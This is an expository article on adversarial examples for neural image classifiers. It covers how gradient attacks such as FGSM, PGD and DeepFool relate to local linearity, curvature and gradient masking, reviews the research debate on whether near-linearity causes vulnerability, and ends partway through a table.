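# Linearity of neural network classifiers, ease of attack, and gradient masking

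## What do linearity and attackability mean for a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and buses. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training sets the weights from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes how VGG-19, an image-recognition network, can recognise a tiger cat in a picture but label the same picture a bus after tiny changes to the pixel values. Adversarial attacks are algorithms that look for such changes.

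Many attacks work by extrapolation. They measure how the classifier's output responds to a very small change in the input, then make a larger change in the most promising direction. If the function is linear, the output keeps changing at the same rate however large the change in the input. This suggests that a nearly linear classifier should be quick to attack, and perhaps that a measure of linearity could also measure vulnerability. Testing this idea requires clear definitions, because researchers apply "linear" to several parts of a classifier and mean several things by "easy to attack".

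### Budgets, scores and boundaries

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is close to the original x and that the classifier labels wrongly. Closeness is a proxy for looking the same to a person. Euclidean distance measures it as the square root of the summed squared changes, while ℓ∞ distance measures it as the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance the attacker may use. Under ℓ∞, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value at once, each up or down by up to 8 units on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

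Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack within a budget ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the ideal version as the share of inputs whose smallest harmful change is larger than ε. Nobody can compute that smallest change exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so evaluators run attacks, which can overestimate the change or find none at all, but can't underestimate it. Suppose that 40 out of 100 images have no adversarial example within the budget, and that the attack fails on 15 of the others. The evaluator reports 55% robust accuracy when the true figure is 40%. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high figure may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack, and that AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, offers no way to tell which.

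For each input, the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision function is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive where the classifier is right and negative where it is wrong, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where it is zero. With two classes, this is the older idea of a discriminant function with a threshold, which *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used in attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files.

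### How gradient attacks search

Training a network reduces its loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ℓ(x), which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

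The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

FGSM moves each pixel by the full budget, up where the gradient of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. This step exactly maximizes the linear approximation of the loss at x. Any failure of FGSM therefore occurs because the loss differs from that approximation somewhere within the budget.

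Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ))]

where α is a step size, usually much smaller than ε, and Π is a projection that brings the input back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. Under ℓ∞ the projection simply clips each pixel's total change to at most ε. The attack commonly starts from a random point within the budget, and evaluators often repeat it from many such points. Biggio and colleagues had already used the same ingredients, gradient steps with a projection back to a maximum distance, though they descended the discriminant function rather than climbing the loss.

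Boundary-walking attacks use only the predicted label. The version by Brendel and colleagues starts from an input the classifier already misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image, accepting only steps that keep the input misclassified.

### A linear classifier, worked through

For example, a classifier with two input values might have the decision function f(x) = w·x + b, where w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The gradient of f is w at every point. At the input x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so the classifier is right.

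The shortest Euclidean path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give its length as |f(x)| divided by the Euclidean length of w, here 20/5 = 4. The change is (−2.4, −3.2), which leads to the point (0.6, 0.8), where the score is exactly zero and any further change in the same direction flips the label.

Under the largest-coordinate measure, the attacker's best plan is instead to lower both values by the same amount ε, which reduces the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The boundary is therefore at a distance of 20/7, about 2.86. The 7 is the sum of the absolute weights, which replaces the Euclidean length in the formula.

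FGSM finds this solution in one step. With a budget of 2.9, it reaches (0.1, 1.1), where the score is −0.3, so the attack succeeds. With a budget of 2.8, it reaches (0.2, 1.2), where the score is 0.4. This failure shows that no attack within the budget can succeed, because no other change lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact in this sense for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes. They trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images that FGSM had altered with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

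Changing b from −5 to 15, with everything else fixed, raises the score to 40 and doubles both distances, to 8 and about 5.71. FGSM still needs only one step, provided the budget is large enough. The change required to fool the classifier is twice as large but no harder to find.

With more than two classes, the calculation is done for every wrong class, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the smallest distance. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. If the runner-up trails by 2 points and the gap closes at 1 point per unit of distance, its boundary is 2 units away. If another class trails by 3 points but the gap closes at 3 points per unit, its boundary is only 1 unit away. The region in which a linear classifier predicts a given class has flat faces that meet at corners.

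### A number for how linear a loss is

Real networks are not linear, so the useful question is how far they depart from linearity near a given input. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define a local linearity measure, γ, as the largest value of

|ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

over all changes δ within the budget. The term δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is the change in loss that the gradient at x predicts, so γ is the worst error of that prediction. Low γ means nearly linear, despite the name.

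Two losses of a single variable show how γ behaves when x is zero and |δ| is at most 0.5. Both ℓ = 2δ and ℓ = 2δ + 10δ² have gradient 2 at zero, so an attacker who looked only at that gradient could not tell them apart. For the first loss, the linear prediction is exact and γ = 0. For the second, the prediction misses the 10δ² term, which reaches 2.5 at either end of the range, so γ = 2.5.

The value of γ depends on the budget and on the units of the loss. If the range shrinks to 0.1, the curved loss has γ = 0.1, because the error grows with the square of the distance. Multiplying the loss by ten also multiplies γ by ten. γ does not measure the slope. The losses 2δ and 200δ both have γ = 0, although the same small change in the input raises the second loss 100 times as much. Qin and colleagues therefore bound the change in loss by the change that the gradient predicts plus γ. At δ = 0.5,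 the curved loss above reaches this bound exactly, with 1 from the gradient and 2.5 from γ.

Computing γ for a network requires finding the worst δ. Qin and colleagues search for it with 50 steps of PGD, a gradient-based method whose reliability is often in question. The search may miss the worst δ, so their figure is a lower bound on γ.

### The loss, the decision function and the boundary

Linear networks, linear losses and flat boundaries are different things, though papers on this subject discuss them as if they were the same. A linear decision function between two classes guarantees a flat boundary but little else.

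The loss can be strongly curved even when the decision function is linear. Multiplying w and b in the worked example by ten raises the score at x to 200 but leaves the boundary where it was, at a largest-coordinate distance of 2.86. The cross-entropy loss is now so close to zero around x that its gradient is of the order of 10⁻⁸⁵, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer rounds the gradient to zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM leaves x unchanged. With a budget of 3, γ is about 10 for the loss, while the same measure is 0 for the decision function. An attacker who uses the gradient of the score instead of the loss succeeds in one step. Qin and colleagues used differences between logits for their strongest attacks because they had found that these lowered accuracy further than cross-entropy did.

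A flat boundary can also come from a non-linear function. Cubing the original score of 20, so that f(x) = (w·x + b)³, leaves the boundary and the distance of 4 to it unchanged. DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats f as linear at the current point, steps to where that linear version reaches zero, and repeats. On the cubed score, each step covers only a third of the remaining distance, and after ten steps about 0.07 of the original 4 is left. Cubing doesn't affect FGSM, because it leaves the sign of every component of the gradient unchanged. A claim that a classifier is too non-linear to attack quickly therefore has to specify the attack.

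Curvature is how fast the gradient of a function changes from place to place or, for a boundary, how fast its perpendicular direction changes. The cubed score has a curved decision function but a flat boundary.

### Smooth is not the same as linear

A function is smooth, as the term is used here, if it has a gradient everywhere and the gradient changes without jumps. The loss 2δ + 10δ² is smooth but far from linear. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), by contrast, is not smooth. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The rest of a ReLU network consists of weighted sums, so the network divides the input space into regions with flat sides. Every logit is an exactly linear function of the input inside each region, but the gradient can jump at the border between two regions.

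Such a network is piecewise linear but not smooth, and its local linearity depends on how many borders between linear pieces lie within the attack budget and how much the gradient jumps at them. For example, a single ReLU has zero gradient at an input of −0.1, so a linear approximation there predicts that no attack will change the output. With a budget of 0.5, however, an attacker can raise the input to 0.4, which raises the output from 0 to 0.4. The approximation's worst error is therefore 0.4, because the gradient at −0.1 doesn't reflect the slope above zero.

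Qin and colleagues trained with a regulariser, a penalty that keeps γ low. The penalty requires a smooth loss, so they replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which rounds off ReLU's corner. Softplus makes the gradient change gradually, but the penalty is still needed to make the network close to linear.

### Attackability has two parts

Attackability has no settled definition. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, define it for an individual input as the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) scores it as one divided by that size, so inputs near the boundary score high. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, study classifiers that give each input several labels. They measure attackability as the worst expected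 error an attacker can cause within a fixed budget, which for a single input reduces to the number of labels the attacker can flip. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines the attackability of a whole population as the probability that, under a linear approximation, an attacker can flip the prediction for a random input within the budget.

All of these concern how far away an error is. A few authors come closer to measuring how long it takes to find one. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) scores robustness by an attack's "converging time", which is a length, although the name suggests a count of steps. It is the gap between two outputs divided by the rate at which the gap closes per unit of perturbation. Applied to the scores of the linear example, with a perturbation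 straight towards the boundary, the formula gives 20/5 = 4, which is again the Euclidean distance.

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, rank images by how readily a given attack succeeds on them. They argue that attackable images cross the boundary after a few steps and robust ones after many more, and conclude that distance to the boundary captures attackability. This holds for an attack that takes short steps of fixed length and has a gradient that points in the right direction. In the linear example, PGD with α = 0.5 needs 6 steps when b = −5 and 12 when b = 15. But FGSM needs one step in both cases, and DeepFool covers a distance of 4 in one step on the plain score but needs many steps to cover the same distance on the cubed score.

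It is better to distinguish distance to the boundary from search effort. Distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier err, so it depends only on the classifier and the input. Search effort is the number of gradient steps or queries an attack needs to find such a change, so it also depends on the attack. Scionis and colleagues count each forward pass (to compute an output) and each backward pass (to compute a gradient) as a query, and report that AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 queries in their comparison.

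On many networks the distinction makes little practical difference. Raina and Gales found that different attacks rank images by required perturbation in almost the same order, as one would expect if they all came reasonably near the true distance. The perturbation an attack needs and the true distance diverge under gradient masking, where a network's gradients do not help to find adversarial examples that exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes masking from real robustness geometrically. A robust network has its boundary farther from the input, whereas a masked network still has a short path across the boundary but its gradient points elsewhere.

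## Are networks vulnerable because they are nearly linear?

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to non-linearity. On this view, wrong answers lie in tiny pockets scattered among the right ones, like rational numbers among the reals, and only a highly non-linear function could produce them. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. This claim is hard to reconcile with later findings that training that makes networks robust also makes them more linear.

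### Many small changes add up

The argument starts with a linear score, w·x + b, and an attacker who can change each input value by at most ε. By increasing the inputs with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights, the attacker can raise the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, that is εmn. The limit ε does not grow with n, so on a large enough image many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

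A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, changing each value moves the score by only about 0.0003, but if all the changes push the score in the same direction, together they move it by 0.96. Random noise of the same size, which moves each value up or down with equal probability, typically moves the score by only about 0.017 if the weights are all of similar size. Most of its contributions cancel, and the remainder grows with the square root of n. The aligned change is therefore √3072, or about 55, times larger than the random one, which is why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack.

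Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to networks. They argued that engineers choose ReLUs and similar units because their nearly linear behavior makes networks easier to train, and that the same property should make networks easy to perturb. FGSM, which uses only the linear prediction, made a maxout network (a relative of the ReLU network) misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.25. Training on images with random noise of that size hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%, whereas a larger network trained on FGSM images had an error rate of 17.9%. When the group moved one digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits followed nearly straight segments and the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range, a pattern that tiny pockets of adversarial examples would not produce.

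However, FGSM's success is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks, because the attack needs the loss to keep rising along its step, but not at a constant rate. For example, a step of δ = 0.5 raises the curved loss 2δ + 10δ² by 3.5 and the linear loss 2δ by only 1.

### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original score w·x also grows with n. If doubling the number of pixels doubles both the score and the change an attacker can make to it, the attacker gains nothing. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, with a little added noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a Euclidean change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on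 the large ones. This is about the same change per pixel, so the attack was no less visible on the large images, even though they had more than 50 times as many pixels.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) come closest to a reply in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They point out that Goodfellow and colleagues ignored that weights shrink as the number of inputs, n, grows. Training usually starts with random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps the output for an ordinary image at about the same scale whatever its resolution. A perturbation aligned with the weights then changes the output by ε · n · 1/√n = ε√n, so the attacker still gains as n grows, but more slowly than the original argument implied. In their experiments this growth persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation.

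The two results differ because they make different assumptions about w·x. With random weights, the contributions of an ordinary image mostly cancel, while the attacker's all add up. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers had weights that resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, so genuine digits produced aligned contributions too. Enlarging an image by interpolation also adds pixels that nearly copy their neighbours. High dimension therefore helps the attacker only when the classifier's weights are poorly aligned with the images it classifies.

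Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Both classes consist of 100 × 100 images whose left half is noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker can reach the boundary in one gradient step, but the step has to be large enough to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would also hesitate to classify the resulting image.

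Their own explanation is that the boundary can lie close to the images. Natural images vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which images hardly vary, it can move much closer to them while changing few predictions. In their example, the data have variance 1 in a useful direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary's perpendicular from 9° to 81° away from the useful direction changes only 0.2% of the predictions, but for an image one unit from the centre along the useful direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The classifier is exactly linear before and after the tilt, so linearity can't account for the difference.

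They found that weak regularisation produced this tilt in linear classifiers and strong regularisation prevented it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in deep networks.

### Random networks are nearly linear

The best mathematical support for the linearity hypothesis comes from networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer and a single output, whose sign gives the class. The inputs have Euclidean length √d, where d is the number of input values. With high probability, the output f(x) and the length of its gradient are then both of constant size, whatever d is. A step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign,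 provided the gradient changes little along the way. That step is only about 1/√d times as long as the input, or roughly 2% of its length when d is 3,072.

The proviso is the heart of the proof. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, state it as a condition on f:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x+v)‖ ≪ ‖∇f(x)‖ for every v with length up to about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖

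If f were linear, the distance from the input to the decision boundary would be |f|/‖∇f‖. The condition therefore requires the gradient to stay nearly constant over a ball just large enough to contain the adversarial example that the linear formula predicts. If the gradient does stay nearly constant, an adversarial example exists roughly where the formula predicts.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a version of the argument with simple constants. Suppose that the output at x is positive and at most a, that the gradient at x has length at least C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from x. The gradient is then still at least 2C/3 long everywhere within that distance. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a,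 so the sign flips.

A ReLU network's gradient jumps, but this does not defeat the argument. In a wide network each unit contributes little to the gradient, so the few units that switch on or off over a short distance change it only slightly. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales of distance for an input of length √d:

- At the microscopic scale, well below 1, the jumps of individual ReLUs matter and the proof has to treat them separately.
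- At the mesoscopic scale, well below √d, the function is close to linear. The adversarial examples lie here.
- At the macroscopic scale, comparable with √d, the function may be very complicated.

A network can thus be highly non-linear as a whole and still be nearly linear over the distances that matter to an attacker.

The theorems now cover many network designs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of non-linear units. Bartlett and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. They also show that some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Daniely and Mehalel prove that one gradient step succeeds with probability at least 95% on convolutional networks,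 the usual type for images, but their proof requires smooth units, which excludes ReLU.

All of these networks have random weights, so they classify nothing useful. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training and are therefore vulnerable to adversarial examples for the same reason.

### Trained networks are less linear

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this directly. They developed an algorithm that finds every point where a piecewise linear network changes slope along a given line, and applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. These lines crossed many linear pieces, more than lines of the same length in random directions did. If the network were exactly linear over that distance, each line would have stayed within one piece.

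Crossing many pieces would not matter if they all had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. The average error was more than 250%, so these networks do not have the nearly constant gradient that the random-network proofs depend on. The linear prediction may still have been useful, since FGSM had succeeded on every one of these lines, and two gradients can differ greatly in most directions but both imply that the score falls along the attacker's path.

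Two other results suggest a middle position. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rely on classifiers being nearly linear at the mesoscopic scale, but concede that the greater success of multi-step attacks shows standard classifiers are not entirely linear there. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that the prediction changed when they moved an image in the directions along which the decision boundary is most curved, but that the scores barely changed when they moved it in the flattest direction. This suggests that a trained network is vulnerable in the directions in which it is least linear.

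### More robust and more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that training a network to resist attack made it more linear, which is evidence against the idea that excessive linearity causes vulnerability. They started with a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, already trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They trained it for 20 more passes through the data on adversarial examples. Before and after, they measured the curvature of the loss around 100 test images by comparing gradients at points a small distance apart. Curvature fell sharply, and the decision boundary became flatter and moved farther from the images.

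The table gives the network's robust accuracy at ε = 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Replacing one gradient step with 20 lowers accuracy by almost 38 percentage points on the original network and by about 4 on the adversarially trained one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe adversarially trained networks as more robust but easier to fool, because simple attacks work on them almost as well as elaborate ones. The two descriptions are compatible because adversarial training moved the decision boundary beyond the perturbation budget for more than half of the images, judging by these attacks, and reduced the computation needed to find the remaining adversarial examples.

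The group also derived a reason why curvature should shorten the distance. Suppose that the loss must rise by c to cause an error, that its gradient has length g, and that its greatest upward curvature is ν. If a quadratic function describes the loss well near the image, the smallest harmful change has a length of at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, the formula gives a distance of 1 when there is almost no curvature, 1/2 when the curvature ν is 4, and 1/3 when ν is 12. Upward curvature makes the loss rise increasingly fast, so the attacker reaches the threshold sooner. The distance is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The average alignment between these two directions was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment and random directions score about 0.02.

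This leaves open whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, penalises the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away in the FGSM direction. Under PGD with 20 steps at ε = 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, one trained with CURE had 36.3%, and an adversarially trained one had 43.7%. On a larger network the figures were 0.0%, 41.4% and 45.8%, in the same order.

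A penalty on curvature might have made the gradients useless to PGD, so the group tried harder attacks on the larger network. Running PGD for 100 steps reduced its accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that does not use the network's gradients was less effective, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. A stronger attack by Qin and colleagues later reduced a CURE network's accuracy to 37.6%, so the original figures somewhat overstated robustness, but most of the gain remained.

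CURE is good evidence that reducing curvature can make a network robust, but it does not prove that curvature alone explains robustness. The penalty may also change how steep the loss is and how far images lie from the decision boundary. CURE networks were also less robust than adversarially trained networks with very similar curvature. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks than in ordinary ones, but did not claim to know whether having fewer pieces causes robustness or results from it.

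### Slope and the error of the linear prediction

A short derivation shows how linearity can accompany both vulnerability and robustness. For any change δ, the loss can be written as

ℓ(x+δ) = ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + r(δ)

where r(δ) is whatever the linear prediction misses. The local linearity measure γ is the largest absolute value of r(δ) within the budget. Subtracting ℓ(x) from both sides and using the fact that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes gives the bound of Qin and colleagues:

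|ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the slope term δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is at most S, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. No attack within the budget can raise the loss by more than S + γ. The FGSM step reaches the maximum slope term, so it raises the loss by at least S − γ, which is within 2γ of the best possible attack. When γ is low, finding a near-optimal attack therefore takes little computation, but whether an adversarial example exists within the budget depends on S and on how much the loss has to rise before the classifier errs.

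The decision function obeys the same inequality. Suppose two linear classifiers with 3,072 inputs both give an image a score of 0.5, and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255. The first classifier's weights all have size 0.01, so the attacker can lower its score by 0.96 and flip the prediction. The second's weights all have size 0.001, so the attacker can lower its score by only 0.096, which doesn't change the prediction. The decision boundary is about 4/255 away for the first classifier and 41/255 away for the second. If the second classifier's score were 2, its boundary would be 166/255 away. All these functions have γ = 0, and FGSM finds the strongest attack on each in one step.

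### Does the bound settle the dispute?

On its own, the inequality mostly restates the vulnerability of real networks and can't explain it, because it holds for every loss that has a gradient at x. It also gives only an upper limit on how much an attacker can raise the loss. For example, the losses 2δ + 10δ² and 2δ − 10δ² have the same gradient at zero and the same maximum deviation from linearity (γ = 2.5) when |δ| is at most 0.5. An attacker can raise the first by 3.5 but the second by only 0.1, because the second soon bends downwards. Non-linearity can therefore protect a classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped, but the networks they built with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist attack had high training error.

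Goodfellow and colleagues described the logits as nearly linear, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Qin and colleagues measured the linearity of the loss. The difference matters because cross-entropy loss, unlike the logits, is never negative. If a change δ raises the linear prediction of the loss by S, the opposite change lowers it by S, but the true loss after the opposite change can't be below zero. So S is at most ℓ(x) + γ, and no attack can push the loss above 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. A misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, so if ℓ(x) + γ is below 0.34, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. Qin and colleagues likewise conclude that, under some approximations, keeping γ and the ordinary loss low is enough, though they got better results on some datasets by also penalising the slope.

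A classifier can have one kind of linearity without the other. In the earlier worked example, multiplying the weights and bias by ten left the decision function exactly linear but the loss strongly curved. Such a classifier is "too linear" in Goodfellow and colleagues' sense and highly non-linear by the measure that robust training reduces, so the two findings are compatible.

This leaves some tension, because Sotoudeh and Thakur counted pieces of the network's own output, and robust networks had fewer of those too. It is also unclear which term of the bound matters more in ordinary networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the slope term predicted the damage closely in their experiments, but the drop from 38.0% to 0.2% under repeated steps suggests that the linear prediction leaves out a great deal. The size of the budget may explain part of the disagreement, since for a smooth loss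 γ shrinks faster than the slope term as ε falls.

The bound also takes the slope as given, and researchers still disagree about why trained networks are so steep relative to their scores. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists near-linearity, high curvature, boundaries close to the data and reliance on fragile features among the competing explanations, and reports no consensus. It rejects the idea that the gap between random and worst-case changes is enough to explain fragility, because even optimal classifiers have such a gap. In one of its examples, each of d random points is its own class. A classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any change up to a length of about √(2d)/2, which is 39 when d is 3,072. A network that fits the same points can fail after a change whose length does not grow with d. Gao and colleagues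 attribute this to the network using only a small part of the information that separates the classes, and so to the direction of its gradient more than the gradient's size.

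## Do gradient attacks converge faster on more linear classifiers?

In principle, they do. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so one gradient predicts the effect of any change to the input. The gradient of a curved score is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. The more the score curves, the shorter the step the attacker can safely take before recomputing the gradient.

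### Curvature and the number of steps

Suppose that the gradient of the score has a length of at least g everywhere the attack goes and changes by at most ν per unit of distance. A step of length t straight down the gradient then lowers the score by at least

gt − νt²/2

The first term is the drop that a linear score would give, and the second is the most that curvature can subtract from it. The guaranteed drop is largest at t = g/ν, where it equals g²/(2ν). At this step length, a score of c falls to zero in at most about 2νc/g² steps. With g = c = 1, this limit is 8 steps when ν is 4 and 24 when ν is 12. When ν is zero, a single step of length c/g is enough.

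This limit is a worst case and ignores the perturbation budget. Curvature can also help the attacker by making the score fall faster and faster along the step. The limit is more sensitive to g than to ν, since halving the gradient's length quadruples it. If the gradient can shrink to zero during the attack, there is no limit on the number of steps.

Curvature also changes the gradient's direction, so a long step can go the wrong way. For example, take the score f(x, y) = 1 − x + 0.2y − 2xy at the point (0, 0), with a budget of 0.6 per coordinate. The gradient there is (−1, 0.2), so FGSM raises x and lowers y. It ends at (0.6, −0.6), where the score is still 1. PGD with steps of 0.2 first moves to (0.2, −0.2), but the gradient there is (−0.6, −0.2), so from then on it raises y. After five steps it reaches (0.6, 0.6), an adversarial example with a score of −0.2, which FGSM missed because it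 used only the gradient at the starting point.

### DeepFool and Newton's method

DeepFool chooses the length of each step so that a linear approximation of the score reaches zero, and repeats this until the label changes. As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note, with two classes this is a form of Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0, which has a well-developed convergence theory.

The one-dimensional case shows how that theory works. If the boundary is a distance e away, the linear approximation of the score is off by at most νe²/2 there. Dividing by the slope g turns this into an error in distance, so after one step the attack is at most νe²/(2g) from the boundary. With g = 1, ν = 0.2 and a boundary 1 unit away, the remaining distance is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.001 after two and one ten-millionth after three.

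This guarantee helps only when e is less than 2g/ν. Otherwise, DeepFool can overshoot, as it does on the score f(x) = 1 − x². At x = 0.1, the score is 0.99 and the slope is −0.2, so DeepFool takes a step of 0.99/0.2 = 4.95, although the boundary at x = 1 is only 0.9 away. It stops at 5.05 because the label has changed, and it reports a perturbation 5.5 times larger than necessary. An evaluator who compared 4.95 with a budget of 1 would wrongly count this input as robust. Clipping the step to the budget fixes this by moving the input to x = 1.1, where the score is −0.21. Clipping works here because the slope has the right sign, which is enough to give the right direction in one dimension. In the two-dimensional example above, the direction was wrong.

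On the image classifiers that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. For one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length and took 1.1 seconds to find on a laptop. An older optimisation method needed over 50 seconds to find perturbations of about the same size. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations were five times larger. This comparison disadvantages FGSM, because FGSM is designed for the largest-coordinate measure and the group ran it with a single ε, large enough to fool 90% of the images. Under the largest-coordinate measure, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times larger than DeepFool's.

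So few iterations suggest that these networks were close enough to linear over the short distance to the boundary. The linear approximation gets worse over longer distances. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, looked for attacks that change only a few pixels, which requires changing each of them a lot. They used DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary, replaced the boundary with a flat surface through that point, and solved the resulting linear problem. They expected to need only one such solution, but it often did not change the label. They explain that boundaries are only locally flat and that a large change to a few pixels can leave the flat region. Their final attack therefore recomputes the flat surface from each new point.

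### Changing the curvature but not the distance

Most experiments on trained networks change linearity and distance to the boundary together. Raising a linear score to an odd power p, like the cube in the earlier worked example, changes the linearity but leaves the boundary where it was. Each DeepFool step then covers only 1/p of the remaining distance, so covering 95% of the distance takes one step when p = 1, 8 when p = 3, 14 when p = 5 and 26 when p = 9. Newton's fast convergence disappears when p > 1 because the gradient shrinks to zero at the boundary, so no positive g exists.

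FGSM needs only one step, whatever the value of p. Less linearity therefore makes DeepFool slower, even though the distance doesn't change, but has no effect on FGSM.

### Training a network to have a linear loss

Qin and colleagues carried out the most direct study of linearity and attack strength. They trained copies of one large CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, using a different number of PGD steps to generate the examples for each copy. They then measured γ, the largest error of the linear prediction of the loss, at a budget of 8/255. They also attacked each copy with their strongest method.

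| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
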